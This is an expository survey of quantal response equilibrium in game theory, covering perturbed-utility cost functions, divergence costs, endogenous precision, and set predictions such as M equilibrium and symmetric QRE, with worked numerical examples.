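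The simplest costs are separable, meaning that V is a sum of terms φ(P_j), one for each action. Allen and Rehbeck (2021), in *A Generalization of Quantal Response Equilibrium via Perturbed Utility*, trace the approach to Eric van Damme's "control costs" of the 1980s, which represent the effort of controlling trembles. Even separable costs can produce the profile that monotone additive shocks cannot, in which Row plays actions worth 4.96, 4.97 and 4.99 with probabilities 0.03, 0.35 and 0.62. The slope of φ only has to be 0.01 higher at 0.35 than at 0.03, and another 0.02 higher at 0.62.

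Allen and Rehbeck argue for a cost function mainly on practical grounds. Only a few shock distributions give choice probabilities in closed form, and the others require numerical integration. With a cost function, the modeller solves a concave maximisation problem instead.

### Every well-behaved shock distribution has a cost

Replacing random shocks with a cost function excludes almost none of the additive-shock models. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) proved in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* that an equivalent cost function exists whenever the shocks have a density that is positive everywhere and the choice probabilities vary smoothly with payoffs.

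1. Let W(u) be the expected value of the best action including its shock, E[max_j (u_j + ε_j)]. For any fixed shocks, the maximum is a convex function of payoffs. An average of convex functions is convex, so W is too.
2. Raise u_j slightly. The maximum rises by the same amount at shock draws where j is best, and stays the same at all others. The slope ∂W/∂u_j is therefore the probability of choosing j, and the gradient of W is the choice rule.
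3. Define V as the convex conjugate of W, so that V(P) is the maximum over u of Σ P_j u_j − W(u). The maximum occurs where the gradient of W equals P, which is at the payoffs that would lead the player to choose P.
4. Taking the conjugate again gives back W, so W(u) is the maximum over P of Σ P_j u_j − V(P). The P that attains it is the gradient of W at u, which by step 2 is the original choice rule.

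Rearranging the last step shows that −V(P) is the average shock of the action the player chooses. This average is zero for a player who always takes the same action and higher for one who switches with the shocks. The cost of concentrating on one action is the loss of this gain. For mean-zero Gumbel shocks, W(u) is µ ln Σ exp(λu_j) and V(P) is µ Σ P_j ln P_j, the entropy cost.

### Costs that no shocks can produce

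The converse is false. Hofbauer and Sandholm's counterexample is a cost that Harsanyi studied in 1973, V(P) = −Σ ln P_j. At the optimum, u_j + 1/P_j equals the same number m for every action, so

P_j = 1/(m − u_j),

with m set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that no additive shocks produce this rule if there are four or more actions.

Suppose three actions are worth 0 and a fourth is worth 9. The player takes the first action 9.61% of the time. If the value of the second action rises to 6, that share falls to 9.37%, a loss of 0.24 percentage points. If the value of the third then also rises to 6, the share falls to 9.11%, a loss of 0.26 points. Strong substitutability requires the second loss to be no larger than the first, so no shock distribution can produce these choice probabilities, even though the violation is tiny.

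Hofbauer and Sandholm also show that a smooth choice rule that can produce every list of positive probabilities comes from a cost function if it meets three conditions. Its cross-effects are symmetric, adding the same constant to every payoff leaves its probabilities unchanged (translation invariance), and its probabilities move in the same direction as payoffs on the whole. Rules that come from additive shocks must also satisfy strong substitutability. The cost approach drops strong substitutability, one of the properties that Goeree and colleagues object to, but keeps translation invariance, so it still cannot explain errors that grow with the stakes.

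For the same reason, most generalised Luce rules have no cost function. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that among rules that make each probability proportional to an increasing function of the action's own payoff, only the logit rule has a cost function. To obtain the power rule, a modeller would have to subtract the entropy cost from the average logarithm of payoffs rather than from the average payoff.

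### Quadratic costs and the linear rule

The shape of the cost determines what happens to bad actions. The table shows the choice probabilities for actions worth 3, 2 and 1.

| Cost function | Action worth 3 | Action worth 2 | Action worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, Σ P_j ln P_j (logit with λ = 1) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic, −Σ ln P_j | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Quadratic, (c/2) Σ P_j² with c = 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

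Under the quadratic cost, u_j − 2P_j must be the same for every action the player uses. If the player used all three, the probabilities would have to be 5/6, 1/3 and −1/6, which is impossible. The player therefore drops the worst action, and the other two satisfy 3 − 2P_1 = 2 − 2P_2, which gives P_1 = 0.75 and P_2 = 0.25. Both sides then equal 1.5, so the third action stays unused until it is worth more than 1.5.

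Whether a cost function allows an action to have zero probability depends on its slope near zero. The slope of the entropy cost tends to minus infinity as a probability falls to zero, so every action gets some positive probability. The quadratic cost has a slope of zero at that point, so an action with a low enough payoff can get zero probability.

For actions played with positive probability, the quadratic cost makes differences in probability proportional to differences in payoff, P_j − P_k = (u_j − u_k)/c. This is Rosenthal's linear rule. With two actions, its slope s is 1/(2c), and the same rule results from random shocks whose difference is uniform between −c and c.

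The quadratic cost violates interiority because it can give actions zero probability, which complicates econometric work. It also violates responsiveness, since raising the third action's payoff from 1 to 1.4 doesn't change the choice probabilities. It satisfies monotonicity only weakly, because two actions with different payoffs can both have zero probability.

Zero probabilities can be an advantage in describing behaviour. A player with a quadratic cost never uses an action that is worse than another by c or more, whereas a logit player uses every action with positive probability. As c falls, players with quadratic costs first abandon strictly dominated actions, then actions that were good only against those, and so on, while still choosing noisily among the rest.

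Transport researchers have a practical reason to want choice rules that can give some options zero probability. Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbed utility Markovian traffic equilibrium*, point out that standard random-utility models send some traffic down every available road, including absurd detours, unless the researcher removes these in advance. Yao, Fosgerau and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbed utility stochastic traffic assignment*, use a cost with zero slope at zero, so each traveller leaves most roads in the network unused. Drivers in these models affect each other through congestion, so they face much the same equilibrium problem as players in a game.

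### Perturbed utility games

Allen and Rehbeck generalize the cost approach further. In their perturbed utility games, V need not be separable and can depend on what the opponents do.

An equilibrium exists if each player's objective is concave and continuous. Given the opponents' probabilities, a player's expected payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities, so subtracting a convex cost makes the objective concave. If the objective is also continuous, the set of optimal choices is non-empty and convex, and a fixed-point theorem that Gerard Debreu proved in 1952 guarantees an equilibrium. This includes the case of zero cost, where players may have many best responses and the result is Nash's existence theorem. A game may have no Nash equilibrium if players' preferences are not concave, as Vincent Crawford showed with an example in 1990.

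One of Allen and Rehbeck's examples multiplies the entropy cost by a weight that depends on the opponents' play. Each player then follows the logit formula, but with a noise scale that depends on what the others do. The weight might be the entropy of the opponents' choices, so that people randomise more when others are hard to predict. In matching pennies, this weight gives an equilibrium at about p = 0.20 and q = 0.71, with a precision of about 2.0 for Row and 1.7 for Column. In such a model, expected payoffs alone no longer determine a player's choices, so strictly speaking there is no quantal response function. But the model offers one answer to Haile and colleagues' complaint that unmodelled payoffs probably depend on what opponents do.

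Non-separable costs can also make actions complementary, so that improving one makes another more common. Allen and Rehbeck show this for a player with three actions and a quadratic cost. The following version is easy to check by hand. Let the actions be Low, Medium and High, with probabilities L, M and H, and let the cost be

V = 10 × [(M − H)² + (M − 1/3)² + (H − 1/3)²].

The first term makes it costly to treat Medium and High differently.

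| Payoffs of Low, Medium, High | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 3 | 8.3% | 45.0% | 46.7% |
| 0, 2, 4 | 3.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |

When High improves, Medium becomes more common too, at the expense of Low. No additive model with a fixed shock distribution can do this.

The drawback is that the cost function treats actions differently according to their names. If Low and Medium are both worth 0 and High is worth 1, the player chooses Medium 35% of the time and Low only 28%. This violates the requirement that actions with equal payoffs be chosen with equal probability. Whether complementarity justifies this violation depends on whether the modeller knows which actions belong together. Allen and Rehbeck also derive a nested logit rule from a cost function that groups similar actions.

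### Optimistic beliefs about shocks

Gui and Taşkesen work in the opposite direction, deriving cost functions from their model of an optimistic player who knows each action's shock distribution and assumes the most favourable dependence between the shocks.

At best, an optimistic player takes each action exactly when its shock is among its highest values. If the player takes an action a quarter of the time, the average shock they receive when taking it is the average of the top quarter of that action's shocks. Because the choice probabilities add up to 1, the shocks can depend on one another in such a way that these favourable events never overlap. The total benefit is then a sum of terms that each depend on only one action's probability, so the player behaves as if facing a separable cost. Gui and Taşkesen prove that the equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game with that cost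 if the shock distribution functions are continuous and strictly increasing where they lie between 0 and 1.

If a shock is uniform between −1 and 1, the highest fraction P of its values averages 1 − P, so an action taken with probability P contributes P(1 − P). Summed over all actions, this is 1 − Σ P_j², the quadratic cost with c = 2 and its sign reversed. For actions worth 3, 2 and 1, the optimist imagines that the second action's shock is in its top quarter whenever the first action's shock is in its bottom quarter, and chooses the second action only then. The third action is never chosen, since its best possible total is 2, which is also the first action's worst. Independent shocks with the same uniform distributions would give probabilities of 0.875, 0.125 and 0, so optimism doubles the second action's probability.

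Exponential distributions give the logit rule, and a family of Pareto distributions gives power-function costs, which include the quadratic cost and approach entropy in the limit. Under technical conditions, any strictly convex cost that is the same for every action corresponds to some common shock distribution. Optimists can therefore produce the 0.03, 0.35, 0.62 profile. This doesn't contradict the limits on additive shocks, because the dependence an optimist imagines among the shocks can change with the payoffs and need not treat the actions alike.

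Gui and Taşkesen present their model as a remedy for the duplicates problem. They compare a train worth 1 with K identical buses worth 0.9 each. Under logit with λ = 1, the probability of taking the train falls towards zero as K grows. With uniform shocks of width 1, it falls only to 0.1. This is a partial remedy at best, because going from one bus to two still lowers the probability from 0.55 to 0.40, and it would also fall towards zero if the train were worth no more than the buses.

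### Divergence costs

A cost can also measure how far a player's choices are from some default. Shukla, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium*, let players maximise λ times expected payoff, minus a divergence that measures the difference between the chosen probabilities and a reference distribution. *Efficient Decentralized Learning of Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) studies the same concept and has the same four authors, so the two papers count as one proposal.

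With a uniform reference distribution, the best-known divergence, Kullback–Leibler, equals the entropy cost plus a constant and gives logit. Other divergences give quite different probabilities. For payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 and λ = 1, the squared Hellinger distance gives 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02. For the same payoffs, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, gives 2/3, 1/3 and 0 at every λ between 1/2 and 1. The player chooses uniformly when λ is below 1/2 and always takes the best action when it is above 1.

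Shukla and colleagues say that their concept is not a regular QRE because it allows actions to have zero probability. Total variation does allow this, but their derivations show that the Hellinger distance gives every action positive probability. Total variation also fails their requirement that the cost be strictly convex. As a result, at λ = 1 in this example, the player has many optimal choices and the response jumps.

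They also describe their model as strictly more general than one based on optimistic beliefs. This seems right compared with the version that fixes each action's shock distribution, since that version allows only separable costs. A cost based on the Wasserstein distance, for example, is not separable, because it depends on how far probability has to move along an ordered list of actions. The reference distribution adds further freedom. It could represent habit, but if the habit favours a bad action, the player may choose that action more often than a better one.

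### Players who choose their own precision

All these models take the strength of the cost as given. Friedman (2020), in *Endogenous quantal response equilibrium*, keeps the logit formula but lets each player first choose a precision, λ, by weighing its cost against the payoff it brings given how others behave. Their actions then form a logit equilibrium in which each player has their own λ. The ordinary logit model is a limiting case, for instance when precision costs almost nothing up to some level and a great deal beyond it. Gressani (2015), in *Endogeneous quantal response equilibrium for normal form games*, earlier proposed a model of the same name in which players also estimate how rational their rivals are.

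Friedman's *Stochasticity in Games* uses matching pennies to compare this model with ordinary logit. Suppose each unit of precision costs 0.1. If Row gains d from playing Up instead of Down, and plays Up with probability q, a small increase in precision raises q at the rate d·q(1 − q) and Row's payoff at the rate d²q(1 − q). Row increases precision until the payoff rate equals 0.1, and Column does the same. In equilibrium, p is about 0.22 and q is about 0.69. Column, who has slightly more to gain from choosing well, chooses a precision of 1.64, and Row chooses 1.17.

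Higher stakes don't always lead a player to choose more precision. A player who stood to gain 4 would choose a precision of only 1.27, because mistakes are already very rare at that level. So if players choose their precision, raising the stakes in an experiment could move the estimated λ up or down.

The model is attractive because it explains differences between players' precisions instead of estimating them freely. With a separate λ for each player, logit can fit p = 0.3 and q = 0.9 in matching pennies. At this point, each player gains 1.6 from the better action, but Row takes it 90% of the time and Column 70%. If both players had the same cost of precision, they would face the same problem and should be equally precise. A common cost of precision therefore excludes this point, unless players are exactly indifferent between the two precisions.

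The 2023 paper *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* attributes limited precision to instability instead of cost. In its account, precision rises with experience until the process in which players respond to each other's choices would become unstable. If the players of matching pennies take turns to respond, precision stops rising at about 0.75, where p is 0.30 and q is 0.78. This gives a value of λ without any data, but it is of little help in games where the process is stable at every precision.

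### How much a free cost function excludes

Like unrestricted shocks, unrestricted costs can fit any positive choice probabilities in a single game, and the proof is shorter. Subtracting a bonus b_j from the entropy cost for each unit of probability on action j makes the player behave like a logit player with payoffs u_j + b_j. Setting b_j = µ ln P_j − u_j then produces any positive probabilities P.

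The model restricts behaviour again if the cost is separable with the same φ for every action, because better actions are then always at least as likely as worse ones. Conversely, some φ fits any positive probabilities that rise with payoffs, because we can always choose a φ whose slope increases through the required points. In a single game, such costs therefore allow the same behaviour as regular QRE. If both players must share the same φ, the model rules out more behaviour, including the point p = 0.3 and q = 0.9.

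A cost function that stays fixed across games also implies cyclic monotonicity, by the same argument as for shocks. By a theorem of R. Tyrrell Rockafellar, choices that satisfy this condition for every cycle of games fit some convex cost function, so cyclic monotonicity is the only restriction implied by a cost function that is fixed across games but can otherwise take any form.

Additive shocks restrict behavior more than a cost function does. Suppose three actions were all worth 4 and are now worth 6, 5 and 2, and their shares change from 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 to 0.40, 0.18 and 0.42. A fixed shock distribution rules this out, because the third action's share rises even though its payoff falls and the others' payoffs rise. A cost function requires only cyclic monotonicity, which here means that each action's change in payoff times its change in share, summed over the three actions, is at least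 zero. The sum is 0.20 − 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.04, so a cost function can fit the data.

The objection is therefore correct for a single game. Across games, an unrestricted cost function rules out some behaviour, though less than an unrestricted shock distribution does. If the cost may also depend on opponents' play, it rules out nothing unless the modeller restricts that dependence, because opponents usually play differently in each game. Researchers who use cost functions should choose a family in advance, as logit users do with entropy. One or two parameters are probably enough.

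### Welfare when noise is a mistake, a taste or an effort

A shock distribution and its cost function lead to the same choices, so we cannot tell from choice data which of them is real. But Allen and Rehbeck point out that the interpretation affects how we measure welfare. If the noise is error, an economist would normally count only the payoffs, but if people like to randomise, the benefit they get from it counts too.

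Suppose a player follows the logit rule with λ = 1 and chooses among three actions worth 3, 2 and 1. If a regulator bans the worst action, the probability that the player chooses the best one rises from 0.67 to 0.73.

| What the noise represents | Welfare with three actions | Welfare after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes (payoff only) | 2.58 | 2.73 |
| Taste for randomising (payoff plus entropy) | 3.41 | 3.31 |
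| Effort (payoff minus the cost of departing from uniform choice) | 2.31 | 2.62 |

If the player makes mistakes, the ban helps by removing the worst one. If the player enjoys variety, or has varying tastes that sometimes favour the third action, the ban harms them. In the third row, the cost is interpreted as mental effort, and choosing uniformly is assumed to take none. The ban then helps by both improving the player's choices and reducing the effort they take.

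The cost functions in the second and third rows differ only by a constant, which is ln 3 with three actions and ln 2 with two. This constant doesn't affect behaviour, but it reverses the conclusion about the ban. Someone who knew the player's choice probabilities at all possible payoffs therefore couldn't tell from them which conclusion is correct.

Allen and Rehbeck cite experiments in which people deliberately randomise, and those who do so in individual decisions also tend to do so in games. This makes it harder to treat all noise as error. But people who randomise deliberately may be hedging because they are unsure which action is better. If so, better information would benefit them more than a wider choice.

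## The case for predicting a set of outcomes

Nobody can observe a shock distribution or a cost function directly, so any specific choice of one is open to dispute. Researchers can avoid this dispute by predicting the set of all outcomes consistent with at least one rule in a broad class. In matching pennies with a prize of 9, the set for regular rules is the rectangle where p is between 1/6 and 1/2 and q is above 1/2.

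Goeree and García-Pola object to choosing a rule after seeing the data. They add that committing to the logit rule in advance helps only partly, because with a finite sample, outcomes in a band around the logit curve also pass a statistical test. They would rather state a few axioms, derive the set of outcomes these allow, and report the size of the set and how much of the data falls inside it.

### Ranking choices by payoff

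*Rank-dependent choice equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and colleagues, 2019) presents the simplest theory of this kind. It requires only that each player's choice probabilities rank the actions in the same order as their expected payoffs do, given how everyone actually plays. By Velez and Brown's result for single games, the profiles that meet this condition and give every action positive probability are the regular QRE. The theory identifies these profiles without using a choice rule.

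We can find the set by checking each possible ranking of the two actions. In the stag hunt where a hare is worth 3 and a shared stag 4, stag is better for a hunter when the other hunts stag with probability above 3/4. If both hunters favour hare, each hunts stag less than half the time, so hare is better for both and the ranking holds. If both favour stag, each must hunt it more than 3/4 of the time for the ranking to hold. If only one favours stag, the other hunts stag less than half the time, so stag is worse for the hunter who favours it and the ranking fails. The predicted set is therefore two separate squares, which cover 1/4 and 1/16 of all outcomes.

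The same procedure works in every finite game. Expected payoffs are sums of products of the opponents' probabilities, so the condition that one action has a higher expected payoff than another is a polynomial inequality, which is linear in two-player games. There are finitely many rankings to check, and no check requires solving a fixed-point equation. Ties aside, an equivalent test is that no player could earn more by rearranging the same probabilities among the actions. Goeree and Louis give a characterisation through inequalities of this type, which resemble those that define Nash equilibrium, in *Online Appendices B–G for M Equilibrium*.

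The sets are small when players have many actions. A player with K actions can rank them in K! ways, and each ranking takes up an equal share of the player's possible choice probabilities. The opponents' choices determine the order of the player's payoffs, and only one ranking matches that order. Except in special games with ties, the whole set therefore covers at most 1/K! of all outcomes, where K is the largest number of actions any player has. With ten actions, this is less than one part in three million.

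This bound shows that regular QRE rules out some outcomes, but it makes the theory look more informative than it is. With ten actions, the best one may still have any probability between 10% and 100%. The set is tiny because all ten actions must be in the right order, including those players rarely take.

### Beliefs that are wrong without consequence

In *M Equilibrium*, Goeree and Louis keep this ranking condition but no longer assume that players' beliefs are correct. An M equilibrium consists of a set of choice profiles and a set of beliefs, each as large as possible, such that any choice profile in the first and any beliefs in the second meet two conditions:

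1. Monotonicity: if an action has a lower expected payoff than another given the player's beliefs, the player chooses it less often.
2. Consequential unbiasedness: the player's beliefs rank the player's actions in the same order as the opponents' actual choices do.

In matching pennies, the set of choices is the regular rectangle. Row's belief about the probability of Left only has to be above 1/6, which makes Up the better choice, and Column's belief about the probability of Up only has to be above 1/2. Row might therefore expect Column to play Left 90% of the time when Column actually plays it 25% of the time. The set of beliefs covers 5/12 of the square, compared with 2/12 for the set of choices.

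A game can have several M equilibria. The stag hunt has two, one for each square. Beliefs support hunting hare when both players put the probability of stag below 3/4. These make up 9/16 of all pairs of beliefs, while only 1/16 support hunting stag. Goeree and Louis expect M equilibria with large sets of choices and beliefs to matter most in practice. They also point out that a game with a single Nash equilibrium can have several M equilibria, so players may fail to coordinate even in a game where standard theory implies no coordination problem.

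Dropping correct beliefs allows almost no new choices. In an M equilibrium, choice probabilities have the same order as expected payoffs given beliefs, which in turn have the same order as expected payoffs given actual choices. The choices therefore also satisfy the ranking condition with correct beliefs. Conversely, correct beliefs always rank expected payoffs in the same order as actual choices do. The two concepts differ only at ties, where regular QRE requires equal probabilities for the tied actions and M equilibrium doesn't restrict them. For almost all profiles, the union of the M equilibrium choice sets therefore coincides with the set of regular QRE, and the looser assumption matters only to a researcher who has data on beliefs.

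Goeree and Louis justify that assumption by saying that players don't need to revise their beliefs if doing so wouldn't change their choices. This is convincing if choices depend only on how the actions rank, but less so if they depend on the size of payoff differences, as they do under the smooth rules that M equilibrium also covers. A logit player with λ = ln 3 who correctly expects Left 25% of the time plays Up with odds of 3 to 1. If the player instead expected Left 90% of the time, Up would seem better by 8.8 instead of 1, and the odds would be about 16,000 to 1. Correcting that belief would greatly change the player's behaviour, even though Up ranks first either way.

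### Nash equilibria that monotone play can approach

The same approach can rule out some Nash equilibria. Suppose two players each have two actions, and both get 1 if they both choose the first and nothing otherwise. Both choosing the second action is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by deviating alone. But the first action is never worse than the second, so players who favour better actions choose it at least half the time. Their behaviour therefore never comes close to this equilibrium.

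Velez and Brown call a Nash equilibrium empirical if it is the limit of weakly monotone play, in which a player chooses one action more often than another only if the first has a higher expected payoff. They prove that these are exactly the equilibria that regular QRE can converge to as the choice rules approach exact maximisation. Every finite game has at least one equilibrium that satisfies Myerson's refinement, which requires worse mistakes to be far less likely. Every equilibrium that satisfies this refinement is empirical, so every finite game has at least one empirical equilibrium.

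Most refinements exclude every equilibrium in which someone uses a weakly dominated action, but empirical equilibrium keeps some of them. A game that Velez and Brown adapt from Myerson shows that the set of empirical equilibria can also depend on how large the payoffs are. The table gives Row's payoffs, and Column's mirror them.

| Row's payoff | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 0 | −7 − c |
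| a2 | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| a3 | −7 − c | −7 | −7 |

Whether the cautious equilibrium (a2, b2) is plausible depends on c. Action a1 is better than a2 if Column plays b1 more than c times as often as b3. When Row nearly always plays a2, b1 is worth about 0 to Column and b3 about −7, so monotone play makes b1 at least as common as b3. If c is 1 or less, a1 is therefore at least as good as a2, and Row won't play a2 almost all the time. If c is 100,000, Row has reason to avoid a1 if Column plays b3 more than once for every 100,000 plays of b1. The cautious equilibrium is thus empirical only when c is above 1, whereas Selten's refinement keeps it at every positive c and Myerson's excludes it at every positive c.

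Velez and Brown expect the cautious equilibrium to be relevant only when c is large, which seems right and which the two older refinements do not capture. They do not expect behaviour to change abruptly at c = 1.

The concept can help people who design auctions and other institutions and want to know the worst equilibrium that could arise. *Empirical bias of extreme-price auctions* (2019) stresses that an equilibrium that fails the test is implausible if play is monotone, but one that passes may never occur. Designers must also assume that behaviour will approach some Nash equilibrium. The paper compares an auction priced at the winner's bid with one priced at the loser's bid, and finds that their surviving equilibria lie in opposite halves of the range of Nash outcomes. This holds even if players need only choose a better action at least m times as often as a worse one, for m close enough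 to 1.

### Symmetric QRE and its two-action theorem

Friedman and Mauersberger look for a class of rules broader than logit but narrower than the set of all regular rules. Their symmetric QRE adds the axioms of translation invariance, label independence and player symmetry to regularity. Additive models with exchangeable shocks already satisfy the first two. Player symmetry requires players with the same number of actions to have the same choice rule.

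Player symmetry allows people to differ. It holds if the people in each role come from the same population, as they do when an experimenter assigns roles at random.

For players with two actions, the axioms require the probability of taking the better action to depend only on how much better it is, through one increasing function H that all players share and that equals 1/2 at zero. Friedman and Mauersberger call the difference between a player's two expected payoffs the player's stakes. They call one player more extreme than another if the first plays their more common action with a higher probability than the second plays theirs. They prove that, in games with any number of players who have two actions each, a profile is a symmetric QRE if and only if it is a regular QRE and the players rank in the same order by stakes as by extremeness, including ties.

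The proof is short. In a regular QRE, a player's more common action is the better one, so extremeness equals H applied to the stakes. Because H is increasing, the rankings by stakes and by extremeness must agree. Conversely, if the rankings agree, one can draw a smooth increasing curve that starts at 1/2 and passes through each player's stakes and extremeness. The profile is a QRE with this curve as H.

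### Symmetry in matching pennies

Within the regular rectangle, Row's stakes are 12p − 2 and Column's are 4q − 2, so Row has at least as much at stake as Column when q ≤ 3p. Row's more common action is Up, with probability q, and Column's is Right, with probability 1 − p. Row therefore plays its more common action at least as often as Column does when q ≥ 1 − p. The theorem requires that q ≤ 3p exactly when q ≥ 1 − p.

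This leaves two pieces. In the larger piece, Row has more at stake and is more extreme, so q lies between 1 − p and 3p. These bounds cross at p = 1/4. From p = 1/4 to 1/3, the height is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 and the area is 1/72. From p = 1/3 to 1/2, the upper limit is q = 1, so the height is p and the area is 5/72. In the smaller piece, Column has more at stake and is more extreme. This piece runs from p = 1/6 to 1/4 with height 1 − 4p, and its area is 1/72.

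Symmetric QRE therefore cover 7/72 of the square, while regular QRE cover 12/72. For example, symmetry excludes the point p = 0.3 and q = 0.9, where the players have equal stakes but Row's choice probabilities are more extreme.

Excluding this point depends on translation invariance. At this point, Row's actions are worth 2 and 0.4, and Column's are worth 0.8 and −0.8. Suppose both players follow a generalised Luce rule whose function g equals 3, 5, 7 and 45 at payoffs of −0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 2. Row's odds are then 45 to 5 and Column's are 7 to 3, which are the odds at this point. Both players use the same regular rule, which ignores labels but responds to the level of payoffs as well as to their difference. Anyone who thinks errors grow with the stakes has no reason to exclude the point. For such cases, Friedman and Mauersberger derive a version of their theorem that replaces translation invariance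 with scale invariance, under which multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same number leaves that player's choice probabilities unchanged.

The two pieces meet only at the point p = 1/4, q = 3/4, where both players have 1 at stake and take the better action with probability 3/4. Any family of symmetric rules with a free noise scale can produce this point, because some scale always makes the probability of the better action 3/4 when the stakes are 1. Logit does so at λ = ln 3, the linear rule at a slope of 1/4, and probit when the difference between the two shocks has a standard deviation of about 1.48. Uniform play is a corner of the larger piece and Nash equilibrium is a corner of the smaller one, so every continuous path of symmetric QRE from uniform play to Nash equilibrium passes through the meeting point.

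The curves predicted by rival formulas therefore share both endpoints, cross at least once in between, and stay within a region that covers less than a tenth of the square. If one of these formulas fits data from this game well, the fit is mostly due to regularity and symmetry. Each formula looks far more precise than symmetric QRE because it predicts a curve with no area, but this precision comes from details of the noise that are hard to test with this game. Friedman and Mauersberger likewise find that the predictions of four models, including probit and Friedman's model of players who choose their own precision, all stay within the symmetric set in a game from an earlier experiment. They advise caution in designing experiments to tell such models apart.

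Symmetry excludes more in some games than in others. Friedman and Mauersberger prove that in almost every two-player game with two actions per player, the condition on stakes and extremeness alone excludes at least 3/8 of the square.

### Implausible equilibria and equilibrium selection

Some of the outcomes that symmetry removes are hard to believe anyway. Suppose three people each decide whether to pay for something that is worth 8 to every one of them and needs only one payer. Paying costs most people 0.3, but it costs one person in ten 1.5. If low-cost people pay 51% of the time and high-cost people 55%, the chance that neither of the other two pays is about 0.24, so paying brings an expected benefit of 1.9, more than either cost. Both types choose the better action more than half the time, so this is a regular QRE, even though high-cost people pay more often. If both types follow the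 same rule and it depends only on payoff differences, high-cost people cannot pay more often, because the gain from paying is always 1.2 higher for a low-cost person.

Symmetry can also determine which Nash equilibrium players reach as noise falls. In one game, both players get nothing unless they choose the same action. If both choose A, Row gets 4 and Column gets 1. If both choose B, Row gets 1 and Column gets 5. The regular QRE form three rectangles. Uniform play belongs to the middle one, which touches the other two at its corners, so regular rules can lead from uniform play to any of the game's three Nash equilibria. Symmetry splits the middle rectangle into two pieces that do not touch, and the piece containing uniform play connects only to the rectangle where both players favour B. Any family of symmetric rules whose equilibria move continuously from uniform play to a Nash equilibrium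 must therefore end with both players choosing B, as the logit rule does.

If Row's payoffs triple, the two pieces meet where Column chooses A with probability 2/9 and Row chooses A with probability 7/9. Symmetry then no longer determines which outcome is selected. The logit rule leads to both players choosing A, but this selection depends on the logit formula in a way that the first does not.

### More than two actions

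With three or more actions, stakes are no longer a single number, and the symmetry axioms often cannot rank two players. Friedman and Mauersberger therefore make a stronger assumption, that choice rules come from exchangeable payoff shocks with the same distribution for all players who have the same number of actions. Each player's choices, under every relabelling of the actions, are then further observations of one common rule. Adapting *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, they show that these observations must satisfy cyclic monotonicity, which requires payoffs and probabilities to move together on the whole, and that the profile must also be a regular QRE.

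They conjecture that these two conditions are also sufficient, but the main example in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE* is a counterexample. Only Row has three actions in that game, so there is no second player to compare with Row. A single player whose choices are monotone satisfies cyclic monotonicity under every relabelling, so probabilities of 0.03, 0.35 and 0.62 meet both conditions, but exchangeable shocks cannot give Row's middle action a probability above 1/3. The two conditions are too weak because they describe players who share a convex cost function that ignores labels, and such cost functions can produce behaviour that payoff shocks cannot.

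### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

A predicted set of outcomes may be too large to be useful. Goeree and García-Pola give the example of two players who each get $10 from A and nothing from B, whatever the other does. We would expect nearly everyone to choose A, but M equilibrium allows any outcome in which both players choose it at least half the time. Symmetry requires both players to choose A equally often, since they have the same amount at stake, but that could still be anywhere from half the time to always.

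M equilibrium can also be too narrow. Consider another game from the same paper, in which Column's payoffs again mirror Row's.

| Row's payoff | R | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Y | 20 | 40 | 100 |

Let r, b and y be the probabilities of actions R, B and Y in a symmetric equilibrium. R is better than Y when r exceeds b, B is better than Y when r exceeds y, and R is better than B when y exceeds b. Suppose r exceeds b. Then R is better than Y, so r must exceed y. That makes B better than Y, so b must exceed y. Then B is better than R, so b must exceed r, which is a contradiction. Assuming that b exceeds r leads to a contradiction in the same way, and if r equals b, all three probabilities are equal. M equilibrium and regular QRE therefore both predict that players choose each action exactly a third of the time.

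Goeree and García-Pola respond to both problems with S equilibrium. It requires only that players choose the best action most often, and that the same action be best under their beliefs and under actual choices. The order of the other actions does not matter. Players must choose each of those other actions less than ε times as often as the best one, where ε is between 0 and 1, so a smaller ε gives a smaller set of predicted outcomes. In the $10 game, if ε is 1/4, players must choose A at least 80% of the time. S equilibrium can also fit the game in which subjects chose B 88% of the time and no regular QRE fits. There, B is the best action whenever R is more common than Y, even though R is then the worst of the three.

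Using the parameter ε to shrink the predicted set brings back the abrupt reaction to tiny payoff differences that quantal responses were meant to remove, as matching pennies shows. At ε = 1/2, the main prediction is that p lies between 1/6 and 1/3 and q is above 2/3, a region covering 4/72 of the square. Row therefore has to play Up more than twice as often as Down as soon as p rises above 1/6, even at p = 0.17, where Up's expected payoff is only 0.04 higher. At ε = 1/5 or less, no region with positive area is left. Symmetric QRE shrinks the set without causing this abrupt reaction.

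### Comparing sets with data

Another objection is that a set prediction specifies which choice frequencies are possible but not how probable each one is. Without a likelihood, the usual methods of estimating parameters and comparing models do not apply. A larger set also always captures at least as much data as a smaller one inside it.

One remedy, due to Selten, is to subtract the size of the set from the share of observations that fall in it. In matching pennies, the set of regular QRE is larger than the set of symmetric QRE by 5/72 of the square, or about 7%, so it scores higher only if its share of the observations is larger by more than that. This measure is transparent, but it relies on the convention that all parts of the square are equally likely in advance. Friedman and Mauersberger instead find the point in the set closest to the observed frequencies and test whether that point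 could have generated those frequencies. The test can reject a theory but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't choose between theories it fails to reject.

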